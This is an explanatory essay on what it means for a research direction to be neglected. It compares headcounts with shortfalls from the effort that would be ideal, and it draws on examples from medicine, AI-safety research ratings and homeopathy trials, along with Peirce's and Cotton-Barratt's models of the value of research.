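# Neglectedness in choosing research: effort measured against the effort that would be good

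## What it means to call a research direction neglected

Cause prioritisation is the study of which problems most deserve more of the world's time and money. Writers in the field often recommend a problem because it is neglected, and they recommend research directions for the same reason. A research direction here is a line of inquiry that a person could join and that is narrow enough for someone to count the people and money already in it. "Neglected" can mean either that few people work on a direction or that fewer people work on it than should. Both are often true at once, so the two meanings are easy to confuse, but a researcher who relies only on the low count may spend years on a question that everyone else avoided for good reason.

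Someone choosing a research direction has many options but only one career. Knowing the worth of a whole field doesn't help her much, since the field will carry on with or without her. She needs to know how much more good will be done if she joins than if she doesn't. Economists call the good done by one more unit of effort, given the effort already there, its *marginal value*. Effort here covers both labour and money, so the unit may be a year of someone's work or a dollar.

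### What one more doctor adds

Medicine makes a good example because the numbers exist. Greg Lewis, who practised as a doctor in the UK, worked through them in 80,000 Hours' *How many lives does a doctor save? (Part 2)*; 80,000 Hours is an organisation that advises people on how to do good with their careers. An estimate of all the health that medicine adds, divided by the number of doctors, gives about 70 lives saved per doctor over a career. That figure is an average. To get at the marginal value, Lewis plotted countries by their number of doctors and their burden of ill health, which he measured in disability-adjusted life years, or DALYs (one DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death). He then fitted a curve:

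DALYs lost per 100,000 people each year = 500,000 / (8.96 + doctors per 100,000 people) + 25,060

(His footnote gives the numerator as 50,000, but only 500,000 reproduces the figures in his text.) The UK has about 300 doctors per 100,000 people. At that level the curve gives 26,678 DALYs, and a 301st doctor lowers this to 26,673. The extra doctor therefore averts five DALYs a year, or 200 over a 40-year career. At 30 DALYs per life, that is about seven lives instead of 70. On the same curve, the 51st doctor in a much poorer country would avert about 140 DALYs a year.

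Each further unit of effort achieves less than the one before, a pattern called *diminishing returns*. Lewis explains it by triage. When he left clinical practice, his colleagues took over the most important work he would have done and dropped the least important work they had planned, so the health service lost its lowest-priority work.

The curve overstates how much doctors improve health, because rich countries have more doctors and are also healthier for other reasons. When Lewis controlled for wealth, education, sanitation and inequality, the effect fell by about half and was not statistically significant. He expects better analysis to reduce it further. The estimate of seven lives is therefore not very reliable, though the difference between the effect of the average doctor and that of one additional doctor seems reliable enough.

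Another correction accounts for what would have happened otherwise. Medical schools have a roughly fixed number of places, so if one applicant goes elsewhere, another takes the place. The *counterfactual impact* of a choice is the difference between what happens if a person makes it and what would have happened if she had not. For the medical applicant, that is mostly how much better a doctor she would be than her replacement. Lewis halves his estimate for this reason, halves it again because nurses and other staff share the credit, and arrives at one or two lives per career. The estimate in *Can one person make a difference?*, part of 80,000 Hours' current career guide, is about three.

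If a researcher doesn't make a discovery, someone else often makes it later. The guide gives the example of David Nalin, a physiologist who helped show that cholera patients could drink a solution of glucose and salt instead of receiving it through a tube or a drip. Someone else would presumably have found this out. But if the treatment saves about 1.25 million lives a year and Nalin brought it forward by only five months, his work saved roughly 500,000 people. The guide describes the five months as a guess, and the number of lives saved is proportional to it. In a crowded direction, the next group may be only weeks behind, so being the first to make even an important finding has little counterfactual impact.

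In a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Donny Feng distinguishes two reasons to care about neglect. An extra researcher may add little because earlier researchers took the best opportunities, or because someone else would have done her work. Both reasons depend on what other people do. Lewis notes that if every aspiring British doctor read his argument and chose another job, the next doctor could probably do a great deal more good.

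Diminishing returns also build up over a longer period in research than in hospitals. A malaria net lasts about two years, so for nets the present level of spending matters. A vaccine needs to be invented only once, and 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* points out that what matters then is all the effort ever spent on the question. The same guide cites *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, which found diminishing returns in research on crop yields, medicine and semiconductor chips. A direction that employs ten people today may have employed hundreds for thirty years, and they may already have found the easy results.

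### Importance, tractability, neglectedness

Hardly anyone can directly estimate how much an extra year of work would achieve in, say, parasitology compared with solar energy. People usually break the question into parts, and the best-known way to do this is the importance, tractability and neglectedness (ITN) framework. The EA Forum's *ITN framework* entry credits it to Holden Karnofsky's work around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, a project of the charity evaluator GiveWell that looked for promising causes for large donors. GiveWell Labs later became Open Philanthropy and is now Coefficient Giving.

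The idea of neglectedness is slightly older than the name. In *GiveWell Labs Update and Priority Causes*, Karnofsky (2012) wrote that he knew of no established philanthropist who listed all the causes one might work on and chose among them by "potential impact" and "underinvestment by other philanthropists". *Refining the Goals of GiveWell Labs* (Karnofsky, 2013) described a search for causes where philanthropic funding and presence were "unusually low relative to the importance, tractability, and opportunities" of the problem. This test compares the effort a problem gets with the effort that would be worthwhile, so a small budget alone is not a reason to choose it.

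Ben Todd's *A framework for strategically selecting a cause* (80,000 Hours, 2013) applied the framework to careers, using terms from GiveWell Labs (important, tractable, uncrowded). Informally, a problem is important if progress on it would make the world much better, whether by helping many people directly or by enabling progress elsewhere. It is tractable if effort produces progress. It is neglected, or uncrowded, if others have not already taken the best opportunities. Todd's examples show how a cause can fail on one criterion alone. A perpetual motion machine would be enormously valuable, but work on it is worthless because nobody can build one. CPR on a dying patient is valuable and possible, but a bystander who shoves a paramedic aside to do it adds nothing.

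To judge tractability, Todd asked in 2013 for definite interventions with strong evidence behind them. Bed nets can meet that standard, but most open scientific questions cannot. The current 80,000 Hours guide also counts untested ideas and long shots with a realistic chance of a very large effect, and it says that requiring rigorous evidence in advance would rule out all research.

The framework also never required a cause to be neglected. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* treats the criteria as proxies for cost-effectiveness and reports that the organisation has put much more weight on importance over the last decade. The organisation will fund work in crowded areas if they are important enough. 80,000 Hours later defined the factors exactly, so that their product is the marginal value, but most people who use the terms are making a looser judgement.

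Karnofsky was also writing for donors. Todd observed that a dollar buys the same things whoever holds it, whereas people bring different skills. Feng adds that an area can have ample funding and still lack anyone able to do the work. How neglected a direction looks can therefore depend on whether we count dollars or researchers.

### Three senses of one word

The meaning of "neglected" had drifted by 2017, when *Complications in evaluating neglectedness* (Oesterheld, 2017) identified three definitions in use and traced them all to pages of 80,000 Hours. Under the first, a cause is neglected if added resources would let people carry out more promising work. Under the second, it is neglected if the person choosing cares about it much more than the rest of society does. Under the third, neglectedness depends only on how many people or dollars are now devoted to the problem.

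Only the definition about promising work bears directly on marginal value. Todd, who supplied it, illustrated it with malaria nets. The first nets go where malaria is worst, later ones go to places with less of it, and eventually almost everyone has a net and another is of no use. Calling nets uncrowded at the start means that the next one would do a lot of good. Oesterheld calls this sense close to an expected-value calculation, which weights the good of each possible outcome by its probability. This also makes it hard to apply, because someone has to do most of the work of evaluating a direction before they can know that it is neglected in this sense.

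The definitions about caring and counting are easier to apply, and Oesterheld suspects that most people use them in practice. He also grants that they fit the ordinary meaning of "neglected" better. But he argues that they matter only as proxies for the availability of promising work, and that someone still has to work out what they imply about it.

A low count of researchers in a direction suggests that adding another would be valuable, because returns diminish. If people pick the best opportunities first, a direction with few people in it should have good ones left. This inference is reasonable within a single direction but much weaker when comparing two. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact*, a 2018 post on the EA Forum, argues that diminishing returns do not guarantee that the less crowded option has the higher marginal value. Suppose that in a direction with 1,000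 researchers the first did 50 units of good and the next would do three, while in a direction with ten researchers the first did two units and the next would do one. Returns diminish in both, but a newcomer would still do more good in the larger direction. Oesterheld likewise attributes the difficulty to curves of diminishing returns that differ in scale and shape from one cause to another.

Under the definition about caring, whether neglect signals good opportunities depends on why other people neglect the problem. If society places little value on those affected, good opportunities should still be there for someone who values them more, but not if society ignores the problem because it is hopeless. Paul Christiano later turned the argument about undervalued groups into a model. In *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, 80,000 Hours warns that neglect is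 a good proxy only where others stay away for bad reasons. Its example is ageing, where very few institutes study how to prevent the physical causes, partly because many scientists think the problem is very hard to solve. Todd reported that GiveWell often found a cause that looked uncrowded from outside to be much less promising after a closer look.

Despite the warnings, counting existing resources has become roughly the standard way to define neglectedness. The EA Forum's *Neglectedness* entry defines the term as the amount of resources allocated to a problem. A 2013 post by 80,000 Hours defined it by the good that more resources would do. The organization now asks how many people and resources a problem already has, and calls an estimate of those resources the most objective measure of neglect. The estimate is objective in that two people who disagree about everything else can agree on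 a headcount, but neither of them needs to know the headcount for its own sake.

### A low count and a shortfall

A researcher choosing a direction would like to know whether it gets less effort than it should. The amount it should get can be defined as what it would receive if people divided a given total of effort across all directions so as to do the most good. A direction that actually gets less than this has a *shortfall*.

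When the total effort is fixed, one direction can have too little only if others have too much, so the claim that a particular direction is neglected could be false. *Everything is neglected*, a January 2026 post signed only "Joey", objects that virtually every issue charities work on is neglected compared with how it should be, since all of them could use more money. That is right if the ideal is unlimited funds, but the objection doesn't apply once the total is fixed.

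Todd's perpetual motion machine shows how far the count and the shortfall can come apart. 80,000 Hours scores problems for crowdedness on a scale where 12 stands for the emptiest, with one full-time worker or none and spending of $100,000 or less. Perpetual motion would presumably earn the full 12, or 10 under the organisation's cautious habit of assuming that at least $1 million goes to any problem. Its shortfall is nil, since the right number of people to put on it is zero. (The full framework would still reject it, on tractability. The mistake threatens people who hear that nobody is working on something and stop there.)

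Tuberculosis research is nearly the reverse case. It receives about $800 million a year according to Coefficient Giving, which puts it at roughly 4 on the same scale, well towards the crowded end. Cancer research receives about 100 times as much, but cancer kills only about eight times as many people, so it gets some twelve times as much research money per death. Tuberculosis research therefore looks underfunded, even though it receives thousands of times as much money as perpetual motion. Whether it is underfunded depends on what researchers would discover about each disease with another hundred million dollars, and we can't tell that from death counts. Coefficient Giving uses both senses of neglect. It asks whether a cause already gets "adequate attention", which concerns shortfall, but it also prefers causes that get less attention than others, which concerns relative amounts. The researcher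 Andrew Critch defined neglect by the shortfall.

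## Neglect as a shortfall from the effort that would be good

In 2020 Critch rated ten areas of AI research by how far work in them might help to keep AI from causing human extinction, or harm on a similar scale. He rated each area's neglect separately. By neglect he meant how much technical progress the area had made compared with how much he thought it needed. He explained that he was not measuring "buzz", because people can talk about an area a great deal while it still lacks results. (Buzz does help to predict later progress, since it brings people in.)

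To apply the same comparison to any research direction, we can count effort instead of progress:

relative neglect = (good effort − actual effort) / good effort

Good effort is the share a research direction would get if a given total of effort were divided in the best way. The ratio is 0% when the direction has exactly that share, and 100% when it has no researchers but should have some.

Suppose five people work on a small direction where ten would be good, and 1,000 work on a large one where 20,000 would be good. The small direction is 50% neglected and the large one 95%. A researcher who looked for the fewest people already working would choose the small direction, but if she went by the percentage neglected she would choose the large one, even though it already has 200 times as many people.

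The effort that would be good is always an estimate, and an error in it affects the two ratios differently. If both estimates are twice too high, the small direction should have five people, which it already has, so it isn't neglected. The large direction should have 10,000 and is still 90% neglected. An error in the estimate is therefore less likely to overturn a claim of neglect when the gap is enormous than when a direction is a few people short.

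The ratio also leaves out how much the missing work is worth. A direction that should have one researcher and has none is 100% neglected, more than either of the others, though that researcher might do barely more good there than in her present job. With diminishing returns, a newcomer would do more good in a direction that has less effort than would be good than in one that has enough or too much. If two directions are both understaffed, where she would do more good depends on how quickly returns fall in each.

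Counting effort makes the comparison easier, but it can miss neglect that Critch's definition captures. A direction with hundreds of researchers and hardly any results is neglected by Critch's definition if the world badly needs those results. Under the ratio, it is neglected only if adding more researchers would be a good use of their time, which it may not be when hundreds have already made little progress.

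Critch had trouble keeping the two meanings of "neglected" apart when he scored human-robot interaction, the study of how people and machines work together. The field is established, lively and not especially small, but he would like all of AI research to move towards it, which makes it very neglected "compared to where I want to see it". He gave it four out of ten for 2020 and said he would have given about three for absolute size. He advised readers hoping to shape a young field to use the lower number, and readers who simply want to do the right thing to use the higher one. His scores can't be read as percentage shortfalls, because if nearly every AI researcher ought to be in the field, the shortfall would be far above 40%.

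### Which effort to count, and who says how much is good

Both numbers in the ratio have to describe the same thing. *There can be highly neglected solutions to less neglected problems*, a 2023 post on the EA Forum, recommends counting the effort behind a particular solution instead of a whole problem. The world spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year on preventing nuclear war and nuclear winter, but only a small part of that goes to preparing for a nuclear winter, for example by finding foods that grow without sunlight. Comparing the whole budget with the need for such foods would make that work look well funded. Similarly, Critch thought that fairness in machine learning as a whole was not particularly neglected by 2020, because so many people were excited about it, but that research on fairness for the sake of society-wide safety was neglected.

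Narrower definitions have a drawback, acknowledged in the 2023 post. There are more solutions than problems, and some solutions haven't been thought of yet, so nobody can list them all. An advocate can also keep narrowing a research direction until nobody counts as working on it. Narrowing helps only if the amount of effort that would be good shrinks along with the number of people counted.

Some writers who define neglect by a shortfall add a condition about its cause. *Defining the Field*, a 2026 blog post that proposes an academic study of neglect, applies the word to questions that get substantially less attention than their importance, tractability or expected value would warrant, but excludes questions that researchers have considered on their merits and decided against. If the researchers decided well, the exclusion is unnecessary, because the effort that would be good is low and there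 is no shortfall. If they decided badly, the exclusion is harmful, because the question doesn't count as neglected even though the shortfall is real and a newcomer who saw the mistake could do a lot of good.

Sociologists of science have a related term, *undone science*. *Risk, innovation and ignorance production in the field of reproductive biomedicine* describes it as research that goes unfunded or ignored, although social movements or civil society organisations often think it deserves more. The typical case is research on the risks of an industrial process, where companies have often paid for many studies supporting the safety of their products. Here the campaigners estimate how much effort would be good, and the companies would presumably give a lower estimate. Both sides can agree on how many studies exist and still disagree about whether the research direction is neglected.

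### When good effort is zero

If the right number of people for a direction is zero, the ratio is undefined because its denominator is zero. It is 0/0 if nobody works on the direction and −10/0 if ten people do. The shortfall is still defined. There is none in either case, and in the second all ten people are excess. Setting the ratio to zero by convention would give a worthless direction the same score as one that has exactly the researchers it needs.

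A research direction can have value and still deserve no effort. When total research effort is fixed, each researcher who joins a direction leaves some other work undone. If even the first person would do only three units of good in a direction, and the least valuable work elsewhere does five, then nobody should work on that direction. If the total were larger, the least valuable work elsewhere might do only two units of good, and the direction would then deserve someone.

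Good effort also changes as tools improve. *Defining the Field* gives the example of the microbiome, the community of microbes living in and on the body, much of which researchers could not study productively until genetic sequencing became cheap. A low headcount before then may have been correct. The same headcount ten years later could be a serious shortfall, even though the question and its importance had stayed the same. (The post adds that people build tools where they expect to use them, so a question that everyone dismisses may wait indefinitely for its tools. In that case the effort that would be good is effort on the tools.)

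### Harmful directions

Research can also do harm. Critch's ratings of helpfulness allow for this because they don't assume that only people concerned about safety will use the results. He gave one out of ten to out-of-distribution robustness, the study of how AI systems perform when conditions differ from those in training, because he expected progress to mostly help companies release AI products faster. He gave the same score to preference learning, which tries to capture what people want in a form that a machine can act on, because he thought companies would mainly use it to model consumers well enough to sell them things. Critch knew this was an unpopular view and invited debate. Someone who believes preference learning makes AI safer will think the same number of researchers is too few.

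Nobody can do a negative amount of research, so the effort that would be good is zero for a harmful direction, just as it is for a useless one. But joining the harmful direction is worse. Suppose a researcher would do five units of good elsewhere. If she joins a useless direction, the world loses those five units. If she joins a direction where she does 20 units of harm, the world is 25 units worse off, and persuading her to leave would be worth as much as five ordinary researchers. The shortfall and the ratio don't distinguish these cases, and a rating out of ten can't. The marginal value does, because it can be negative.

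The gain from leaving may be smaller than that sum implies. Critch points out that companies have strong commercial reasons to work on robustness. An employer with such reasons will probably replace anyone who leaves.

A direction may also be harmful only in part. Critch describes agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are and how they decide, as open to misuse. He thinks an arbitrary contribution to it isn't necessarily helpful, but one aimed at a real ethical problem could be extremely helpful. He thinks human-robot interaction is good on the whole, but he has seen researchers in it work specifically on deceiving people. In such cases, a single figure for the whole area doesn't show that some of the work should grow and some shouldn't be done at all.

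Often the harm is possible but not certain. A research direction might have a 90% chance of doing ten units of good and a 10% chance of doing 200 units of harm. Its expected value is 9 − 20, or −11. Although the direction will most likely turn out well, the effort that would be good is zero unless someone finds a way to reduce the risk.

### Directions of unknown value

A research direction can have "no estimated value" because someone estimated its value at zero or because nobody has estimated it. Only an estimate of zero is a reason to stay away. If nobody has assessed the direction, a small chance of very high value can make its expected value positive, though the same people may still do more good working on something else.

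Suppose a year of ordinary research does ten units of good. A new direction has a 1% chance of working, and if it works, each year spent on it does 500 units. The expected value of a year there is five units, so it would be a mistake to staff the direction on that basis. But if one researcher could find out in a year whether it works, she would give up only the ten units she would have done elsewhere. If it does work, ten later years of work would each do 490 units more than they would have done otherwise, or 4,900 in all. At a 1% chance, the expected gain from the test is 49 units, nearly five times what she gives up.

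Good effort for this direction is therefore one researcher for one year. If nobody is working on it, it is 100% neglected. If a researcher runs the test and the answer is no, good effort falls to zero and the direction is no longer neglected, even though nobody is working on it once more.

A commenter on the 2023 post about neglected solutions argued that when we lack the information to evaluate an idea, we should work out what the information would cost and what the possible outcomes are worth, rather than simply discard the idea. The commenter also complained that funders tend to reject proposals because of doubts that would be better settled by a trial than by a sceptic's intuition.

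The argument is easy to abuse, because an enthusiast can attach a 1% chance to anything. With the figures above, the test is worth running only if the chance of success is more than about one in 500. Perpetual motion falls far below that threshold, since established physics rules it out. For many new ideas, nobody can say whether the chance is one in 50 or one in 5,000, so the decision depends mostly on how few resources the test needs.

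It also rests on the test being able to give the right answer. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, gave a formula for the probability that a statistically significant finding is true:

probability = (1 − β)R / (R − βR + α)

R is the ratio of true to false hypotheses among those that a field tests. 1 − β is the study's power, its chance of detecting an effect that exists, and α is its chance of a false alarm, usually 5%. With the 1% chance from the invented case and a power of 80%, a positive result raises the probability that the hypothesis is true to only about 14%. Ioannidis also adds bias, the share of analyses that should have found nothing but that researchers report as findings. With a bias of 10%, the probability is about 5%.

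An isolated success is less informative when more teams are testing the same idea. If ten teams test, without bias, an idea that has a 1% chance of being true, and we hear only that at least one succeeded, the probability that the idea is true rises to about 2.5%. Someone who sees all ten results can judge much better, but journals and newspapers often show only the exciting one. A researcher who relies on published successes to estimate the value of a direction will therefore tend to overrate it, especially if it is popular.

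### Homeopathy, a field with nothing to find

In the extreme case, Ioannidis described a *null field*, which has no true effects to discover. R is zero there, so the formula gives zero however good the studies are. Any effects reported beyond what chance would produce measure the studies' bias, so of two null fields, the one with larger reported effects is more biased. His example was a literature linking 60 nutrients to some cancer when none of them actually affects the risk.

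Sigurdson, Sainani and Ioannidis (2023), in *Homeopathy can offer empirical insights on treatment effects in a null field*, tried this on a real literature. Homeopathic remedies are so diluted that they typically contain no active ingredient, and their proposed mechanisms contradict well-known physical laws. Sigurdson and colleagues therefore assumed that the remedies have no effect, and examined what the published trials of such treatments look like.

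The team drew 50 trials from 13 of the most cited homeopathy meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many trials), taking at most ten from each. All 50 were randomised, placebo-controlled trials dating from 1978 to 2012. For each trial the team calculated Hedges' g, the difference between the treated and placebo groups in standard deviations. Where the original analysis had compared treated patients with their own condition at the start, the team recalculated the effect against placebo.

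The average effect was 0.36 standard deviations in favour of homeopathy, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.21 to 0.51. That corresponds to an odds ratio of 1.94, so the odds of a good outcome were nearly twice as high with the remedy as with the placebo. Forty of the 50 trials favoured homeopathy, 17 of them by a statistically significant margin. With no effect and no bias, chance would produce about one significant result in that direction.

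Sigurdson and colleagues looked for three kinds of error and found at least one in half of the trials. In 18 trials the researchers made many comparisons without correcting for the number, and in nine they mistook a change within the treated group for a difference from placebo. Thirty-four papers said something positive about homeopathy's effectiveness in their main conclusion, and in 17 of these the primary analysis did not support it. Thirty-one recommended further research.

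An outsider trying to find out whether homeopathy was a promising direction would have found encouraging signs. The *Lancet* and the *BMJ* had each published three of the trials. Both reputable open-access journals and journals on a list of questionable ones cited trials with larger effects more often. Of the seven meta-analyses that gave an overall effect, six favoured homeopathy, four of them significantly. Earlier comparisons had found that homeopathy trials scored as well as trials of conventional medicine, or better, on common quality checklists. One possible reason is that a remedy with no effects, not even side effects, is easy to disguise as a placebo. Another is that authors in any field learn to include the features that journals check for.

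Sigurdson and colleagues recommend comparing a result with the expected level of bias, where possible, instead of with zero. A homeopathy trial that reports an effect of 0.36 has produced the ordinary result for a treatment that does nothing. But we can't simply subtract 0.36 from results in other fields, because bias differs from field to field and the team did not measure it anywhere else. They also caution that other null fields may look different from homeopathy.

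The study also depends on the assumption, based on physics and chemistry, that homeopathy is ineffective. The team did not show this from the 50 trials, and a reader who rejects the assumption can take the same average as evidence of a moderate benefit. The case against homeopathy as a research direction came mostly from knowledge outside its own literature.

Such knowledge isn't always available. Before large genetic studies became possible, researchers looked for the causes of disease by testing one or a few likely genes at a time. No law of physics ruled this approach out. According to *When Null Hypothesis Significance Testing Is Unsuitable for Research*, researchers reported thousands of associations, and only 1.2% of these held up when large consortia checked them with accurate measurements. So the field was close to null as practised, but finding that out took a great deal of work,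 and anyone joining it at its height would have had no simple way to know.

In 2010, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee came close to saying that the right amount of effort for homeopathy research is zero. The committee had examined the British government's policies on homeopathy. UK Parliament's *MPs urge government to withdraw NHS funding of homeopathy* (2010) summarises its findings that homeopathy works no better than placebo and that the explanations for why it might work are scientifically implausible. The government accepted that there was no evidence of an effect beyond placebo but did not intend to change its policy on paying for the treatment. Corbyn (2010), in *MPs call for halt to public funds for homeopathy*, reported that the committee wanted public investment in research to stop, along with investment in treatment and regulation.

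The committee's case against more research, which a BMJ blog quoted on the day of the report, was partly about money. The members said that there had been enough testing and that funding was scarce, and they could not see how more research was justified "in the face of competing priorities". That reasoning holds if the same money would do more good elsewhere, even if another trial would still teach somebody something.

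They were also judging *further* trials. While the National Health Service was paying for homeopathy, it was worth knowing whether the treatment worked, so a good trial would have been useful even if the result was negative. A null field can deserve some effort until people know that it is null. The old trials were still useful after that, because Sigurdson and colleagues used them to learn about bias in medical research. Studying bias is a different direction from testing remedies, and it can deserve researchers even when testing remedies deserves none.

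### Is everything neglected?

Joey objects to this approach in *Everything is neglected*. If every cause gets less than it should, a donor learns nothing from hearing that one of them does. A campaigner may say that stopping climate change would take $9.2 trillion a year and that the world spends $15 billion, but bed nets also get less than they should, since nobody should die for lack of a $3 net.

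Joey also observes that charitable giving has stayed at around 2% of income for decades, so a charity that raises a dollar normally takes it from another charity. Joey sees this as a reason to stop asking what a cause should ideally get, but it also answers the objection. If total giving can't grow, the total shortfall equals the total excess, and anyone who says one cause has too little should be prepared to say which others have too much. The climate campaigner's $9.2 trillion figure was not part of such a calculation.

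This answer works only if we say which total is fixed. Take three research directions, A, B and C, which now have 60, 30 and 10 researchers. Suppose that the best division gives 30% of any total to A, 30% to B and 40% to C. The verdict on each direction then changes with the total we assume:

| Total to divide | A (60 now) | B (30 now) | C (10 now) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 researchers | 30 too many | right number | 75% neglected |
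| 200 researchers | right number | 50% neglected | 88% neglected |
| 300 researchers | 33% neglected | 67% neglected | 92% neglected |

With 300 researchers to divide, everything is neglected, as Joey complains. If the extra 200 people now do something much less useful, the claim that everything is neglected is true and worth making. Joey mentions that Americans spend $15 billion a year on ice cream. If that money counts as part of the total, perhaps every serious charity is short of money. But that is an argument for giving more to charity, and it doesn't help anyone choose between charities.

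C is the most neglected direction in every row, so in this example the choice of total affects whether we call a direction neglected but not how the directions rank. The ranking could change if the shares varied with the total. If C had room for only 40 useful researchers, then with 300 to divide, A and B would get 130 each. C would be 75% neglected and B 77%, so B would be the most neglected.

A fixed total of researchers must also include only people who could move between the fields being compared. Someone who has spent twenty years running clinical trials can't take up particle physics next spring, so an excess of researchers in medicine doesn't mean a shortfall in physics can be filled. Working out how much effort would be good also requires estimating the value of every direction in the pool. *Defining the Field* notes that claims of neglect are easy to make and hard to verify, and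 most people who make them have done nothing like this calculation.

Joey proposes a less demanding method, which compares a cause only with the alternatives a donor is considering and describes those alternatives narrowly. A donor interested in the climate might compare work on food systems with work on clean energy and leave out education. This is sensible for a researcher with two job offers, who can ask where she would do more good without considering how the rest of the world's effort should be distributed.

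The advice goes wrong if a researcher compares headcounts, or if all of her options are bad. Sigurdson and colleagues found that few trials of a specific homeopathic remedy had tested the same one as another trial, so a homeopathy researcher choosing what to test next will easily find a remedy that nobody has tried. By headcount, it is the most neglected of her realistic options. But the effort that would be good is zero for all of them, and she will discover this only if she looks beyond homeopathy.

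A short post on the EA Forum's *Cause prioritization* page recommends looking directly at how important and tractable a cause is at the current margin, and dropping neglectedness except perhaps as a way to scan thousands of possible causes. This is hard to dispute for one person's choice, since anyone who can estimate how much effort would be good already has most of what she needs to estimate her own marginal value. But the shortfall helps a funder decide how many researchers to pay for, because knowing that one more researcher in direction C would do a lot of good is not enough to choose between three and thirty. If the total is 100, the funder should pay for thirty, and they should come from A.

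## What models say about the value of one more researcher

How many people a research direction should have depends on how quickly the value of another researcher falls as people join. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce published a model of this in 1879, while he was measuring gravity for the United States Coast Survey.

### Peirce's rule

In his *Note on the Theory of the Economy of Research*, which now appears in *Volume 7* of his collected papers, Peirce tried to find out how to get the most valuable addition to knowledge from a given amount of money, time and energy. He measured progress by the probable error of a result, r, which is roughly how far off the result is likely to be. More observations make r smaller, but if the observations are independent, it takes four times as many to halve it. Once r is small, reducing it further is also worth less. Peirce called the value of a small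 improvement divided by its cost the *economic urgency* of a question:

urgency = (h / k) × r⁴ / √(a + r²)

Here h stands for the value of the knowledge, k for the cost of the investigation, and a for a constant amount of uncertainty from other sources. Doubling the value of the knowledge doubles the urgency. Doubling r multiplies the urgency by between eight and sixteen, because urgency varies with r³ when the error is large and with r⁴ when it is small. Peirce concluded that our ignorance of a question matters three to four times as much as the value of the answer or the cost of the work. (He was comparing the exponents.)

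His rule was to work on the most urgent question until its urgency falls to that of another, then to carry on both so that they stay equal, and so on. If C is the total to spend, x₁, x₂ and so on are the amounts spent on each question, and y₁, y₂ and so on are their urgencies, the best division satisfies

C = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + …

y₁ = y₂ = y₃ = …

Mapping Ignorance's *The Grand Bazaar of Wisdom (2)* (2013) restates this in modern terms by saying that the marginal utility of every line of research should be the same. If one question had a higher marginal value than another, we could do more good by moving a little effort to it. In another passage, *§23. Economy of Research*, Peirce added that it may not be worth getting any information on some subjects, in which case the right amount of effort to spend on them is zero.

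Peirce applied the rule to his own pendulums. The experimenter swings a reversible pendulum part of the time with its heavy end up and the rest with its heavy end down, and Peirce calculated how to divide a fixed amount of time between the two positions. If the experimenter could remove certain disturbances, each position should get time in proportion to the distance from the point of support to the centre of mass.

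According to Mapping Ignorance, Peirce's note went almost unnoticed for a century, until the philosopher Nicholas Rescher wrote about it in the 1970s. Wible (1994), in *Charles Sanders Peirce's economy of research*, thinks there is a case for calling it the first piece of modern scientific research in economics. Peirce assumed that the aim is to find the truth. For people who want personal distinction, he wrote, "the economics of the problem are entirely different".

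The rule works only if returns diminish. Peirce thought they do in every science, and his example was chemistry. Dr Wollaston had made great discoveries with a few test tubes on a tea tray, while in Peirce's day a thousand chemists with elaborate equipment could not match those discoveries.

### Three factors whose units cancel

Most research directions have no probable error that we could put into Peirce's formula. The ITN framework splits marginal value into parts that are easier to guess. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, a 2022 post on the EA Forum, gives the formal definitions, here with researchers in place of dollars:

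importance = good done / % of the problem solved

tractability = % of the problem solved / % increase in resources

neglectedness = % increase in resources / extra researcher

When we multiply the three factors, the percentages cancel and leave the good done per extra researcher, which is the marginal value. Suppose that solving 1% of a problem does 300 units of good, and that 1% more researchers would solve another 0.1% of it. If 50 people work on the problem, one more is an increase of 2%, so she does 300 × 0.1 × 2 = 60 units of good. If 500 people work on it and the other factors are the same, she does 6 units.

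The formula is accurate only for small increases. A commenter on *Against neglectedness*, a post that criticises the framework, imagined a village where each person has received $2,000, which has done nine units of good. Another $1,000 each would add three units, doubling the original amount to $4,000 would add five, and ending poverty would bring the total to 15. Doubling therefore solves a third of the problem, and $1,000 is half a doubling, so the formula gives 15 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 2.5 units instead of three. The commenter concluded that the formula ignores diminishing returns, but the error comes from measuring tractability over a whole doubling, because the second $1,000 does less good than the first. If we measure tractability over the first $1,000, the formula gives three.

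### Problems of unknown difficulty

Tractability is especially hard to estimate in research, because nobody knows how much work an unsolved problem needs. Owen Cotton-Barratt (2014) built a model for this situation in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, a report for the Future of Humanity Institute. Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* explains the first part of the model, in which a problem has a difficulty D. Work on the problem achieves nothing until the total effort reaches D, and then the problem is solved completely.

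We don't know D, or even how many digits it has. As a rough test of this kind of ignorance, no tenfold range should seem more than 30% likely to contain D. We can then treat every doubling of effort as equally likely to bring success, from the lowest plausible difficulty, L, to the highest, U:

chance of success by the time effort reaches z = ln(z/L) / ln(U/L)

(ln is the natural logarithm.) Suppose L is 10 researcher-years and U is 100,000. That range covers four tenfold steps, each with a 25% chance of containing the answer. But the first step takes only 90 researcher-years and the last takes 90,000.

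If people have put in z years without success, they can rule out every difficulty below z, which raises the chance somewhat:

chance of success from the next year of work = 1 / (z × ln(U/z))

In the example, this is 0.14% after 100 years of work and 0.02% after 1,000. So the expected returns diminish even though the problem has an abrupt threshold, because we don't know where the threshold is.

Cotton-Barratt then estimated what an earlier solution is worth. If R people are working on a problem each year, one extra year of work brings the solution forward by 1/R years. If the solution does B units of good a year, the extra work does B/R units. Let p be the chance that someone solves the problem before total effort reaches U, and suppose that annual effort grows steadily. Then, roughly,

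value of one more unit of effort = B × (1/R) × p / ln(U/z)

B corresponds to importance, 1/R to neglectedness, and the last factor to tractability. Cotton-Barratt had not set out to reproduce the three-factor framework, and he took the match as some evidence that the framework is sound.

He used nuclear fusion as an example. Suppose the world spends $5 billion a year on it, success would be worth $1,000 billion a year, and there is a 50% chance of success by the time total spending reaches 100 times what it is now. Then an extra dollar does about $22 of good. These were rough guesses, and he said the result justified a more careful calculation. The answer depends on the logarithm of the 100-fold figure, so if the 50% chance required 10,000 times the spending to date, the answer would only fall by half, to $11.

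Cotton-Barratt also considered how much a sole funder should spend on a problem. If the funder waits a year, the money earns interest at a rate i. If the funder spends it on research now, the gain is kB/z, where k is tractability, B is the yearly benefit of a solution, and z is total spending so far. The two are equal when z = kB/i, so the right total for each problem is proportional to its importance times its tractability. With 3% interest and k at 1/15, the total should be about twice the yearly benefit of a solution.

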